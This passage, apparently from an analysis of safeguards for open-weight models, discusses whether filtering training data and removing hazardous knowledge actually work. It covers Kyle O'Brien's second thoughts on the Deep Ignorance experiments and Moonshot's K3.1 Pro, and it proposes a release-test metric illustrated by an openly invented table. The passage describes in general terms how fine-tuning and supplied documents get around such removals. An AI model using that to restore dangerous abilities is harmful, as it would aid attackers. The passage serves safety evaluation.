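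They list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models, several of which concern filtering. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filters. A filter also has to work in every language in the training data, and the developer may not discover that it failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computers. Moonshot's results are an early sign that it may not.

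### O'Brien's second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien's *Deep Ignorance* experiments are the best evidence for filtering, but by autumn 2026 O'Brien worried that they had made filtering look too good. The paper had reported that fine-tuning and documents supplied to the model could get around the filter. O'Brien now thought it should have put that first, as a warning that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

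O'Brien also withdrew a 2025 argument that a model with a search tool gives an attacker little extra help because a person could use the same tool. That argument was based on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can program but still gets far more done with AI agents running experiments day and night, so a person's access to the same tools no longer seems a good reason to discount what a model adds.

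O'Brien thinks a robust open-weight model would be unable to learn the dangerous subject, or to reason about it when someone supplies a document. No one knows how to build such a model, and O'Brien thinks it will take new science, not just more filtering. Aggressive filtering might work for a while but would fail as models improve. O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest in tamper resistance immediately, partly so that safety research can keep benefiting from open models.

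One reply asked which companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, since open-weight developers had said little about it. Another argued that companies that advertise their filtering tend to publish poor models, so it hardly matters whether the filter works. O'Brien gave K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since it was a powerful model and the headlines about its reduced hacking ability left out how weak the reduction was. The critic still expected the weights due in November to be for a less important model than the one Moonshot was demonstrating. However, AISI described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which counts against that prediction.

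O'Brien is right that filtering can't be the only safeguard, and K3.1 Pro shows that it may achieve little when applied late and narrowly. Filtering may still help in biology, where an attacker without the right papers has to find them. O'Brien's proposed alternative would also have a drawback. If nobody can teach a model virology, a vaccine laboratory can't adapt it by fine-tuning it on its own data, and being able to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to publish its weights.

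### What a release test should report

The useful measure of a removal is how much protection it still gives after an attack. Let S₀ be the score of a model trained without the removal and S₁ the score of the version for release. After an attack with budget b, the remaining protection is:

protection(b) = S₀(b) − S₁(b)

Moonshot published this figure only for a budget of zero, where it was 9.5 points. Wallace and colleagues published S₁ after a very large attack, but had no matching model on which to measure S₀. Neither release shows how long the benefit of removal lasts.

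The table uses invented numbers to show what a full set of results might look like. The percentages are scores on a test of hazardous knowledge.

| Condition | Without removal | Version for release | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on 1 million tokens | 82 | 45 | 37 |
| Fine-tuned on 300 million tokens | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Relevant documents supplied | 88 | 84 | 4 |
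| 300 million tokens and documents | 90 | 89 | 1 |

A developer could truthfully announce that removal had cut the score by 50 points, but that drop applies only to the first row. The removal would hinder someone with little training text and no documents, but hardly anyone with plenty of training text and the documents.

The last column shows whether the removal worked, and the third shows whether the model is safe to publish. A model that never scored above 30% in any row might be safe even if the removal had no effect. But K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks after the removal, and that figure matters more to a potential victim than the 9.5 points.

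A developer should state how many tokens and how much computing the attackers used, the quality of the text and how many training settings they tried, and should report the most successful attack. At least one attack should use harmless text, to check for knowledge still hidden in the weights. For cybersecurity, the test with documents should also give the model the software tools a real attacker would use.

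Developers need to report separately how removing dangerous knowledge affects legitimate users. Moonshot could report how well K3.1 Pro finds and repairs flaws with and without the removal, and a developer who filters biology could do the same for harmless virology.

The comparison requires a second model trained without the removal. This was feasible for Moonshot because its two versions differed only in the later stages of training. Testing a filter applied before pretraining would mean running the longest stage twice, so a developer might compare two smaller models instead, which would give a less certain answer about the large one.

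Outsiders should be able to repeat the test before the developer publishes the weights, while it can still change course. Casper and colleagues recommend research into staged releases, in which developers offer limited access first and can revise their safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. Moonshot set its deadline for releasing the weights 12 days after launching the hosted model. AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 about five weeks after that deadline, too late to affect the release, though defenders could still use the result as a warning.

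Regulators may eventually need these figures too. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help discover software vulnerabilities. If officials applied such rules to open weights, they would have to decide which models the rules cover, and a score for a model as released would understate what it could do after a foreign buyer modified it.
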